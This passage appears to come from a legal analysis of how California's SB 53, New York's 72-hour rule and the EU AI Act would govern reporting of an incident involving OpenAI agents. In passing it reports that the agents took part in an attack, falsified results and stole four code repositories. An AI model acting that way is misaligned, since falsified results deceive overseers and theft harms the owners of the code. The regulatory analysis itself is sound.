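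The deadline is uncertain too. SB 53 counts the 15 days from the developer's discovery of the incident. OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their own agents on 20 July, which would give a deadline of 4 August. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying results, so OpenAI could argue for a later date. New York's 72-hour limit would leave much less time to settle such questions if a similar incident happened in 2027 and met the state's definition.

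Article 12 of the AI Act would not have applied, because these were internal tests, not a high-risk system in use. The Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. That requirement might cover GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is less certain that it covers the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. It is also doubtful that the theft of four code repositories harmed property seriously enough to qualify as a serious incident.

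California's incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly summary of such incidents. SB 53 requires the summary to be anonymised and aggregated, so it may not show whether OpenAI filed a report.
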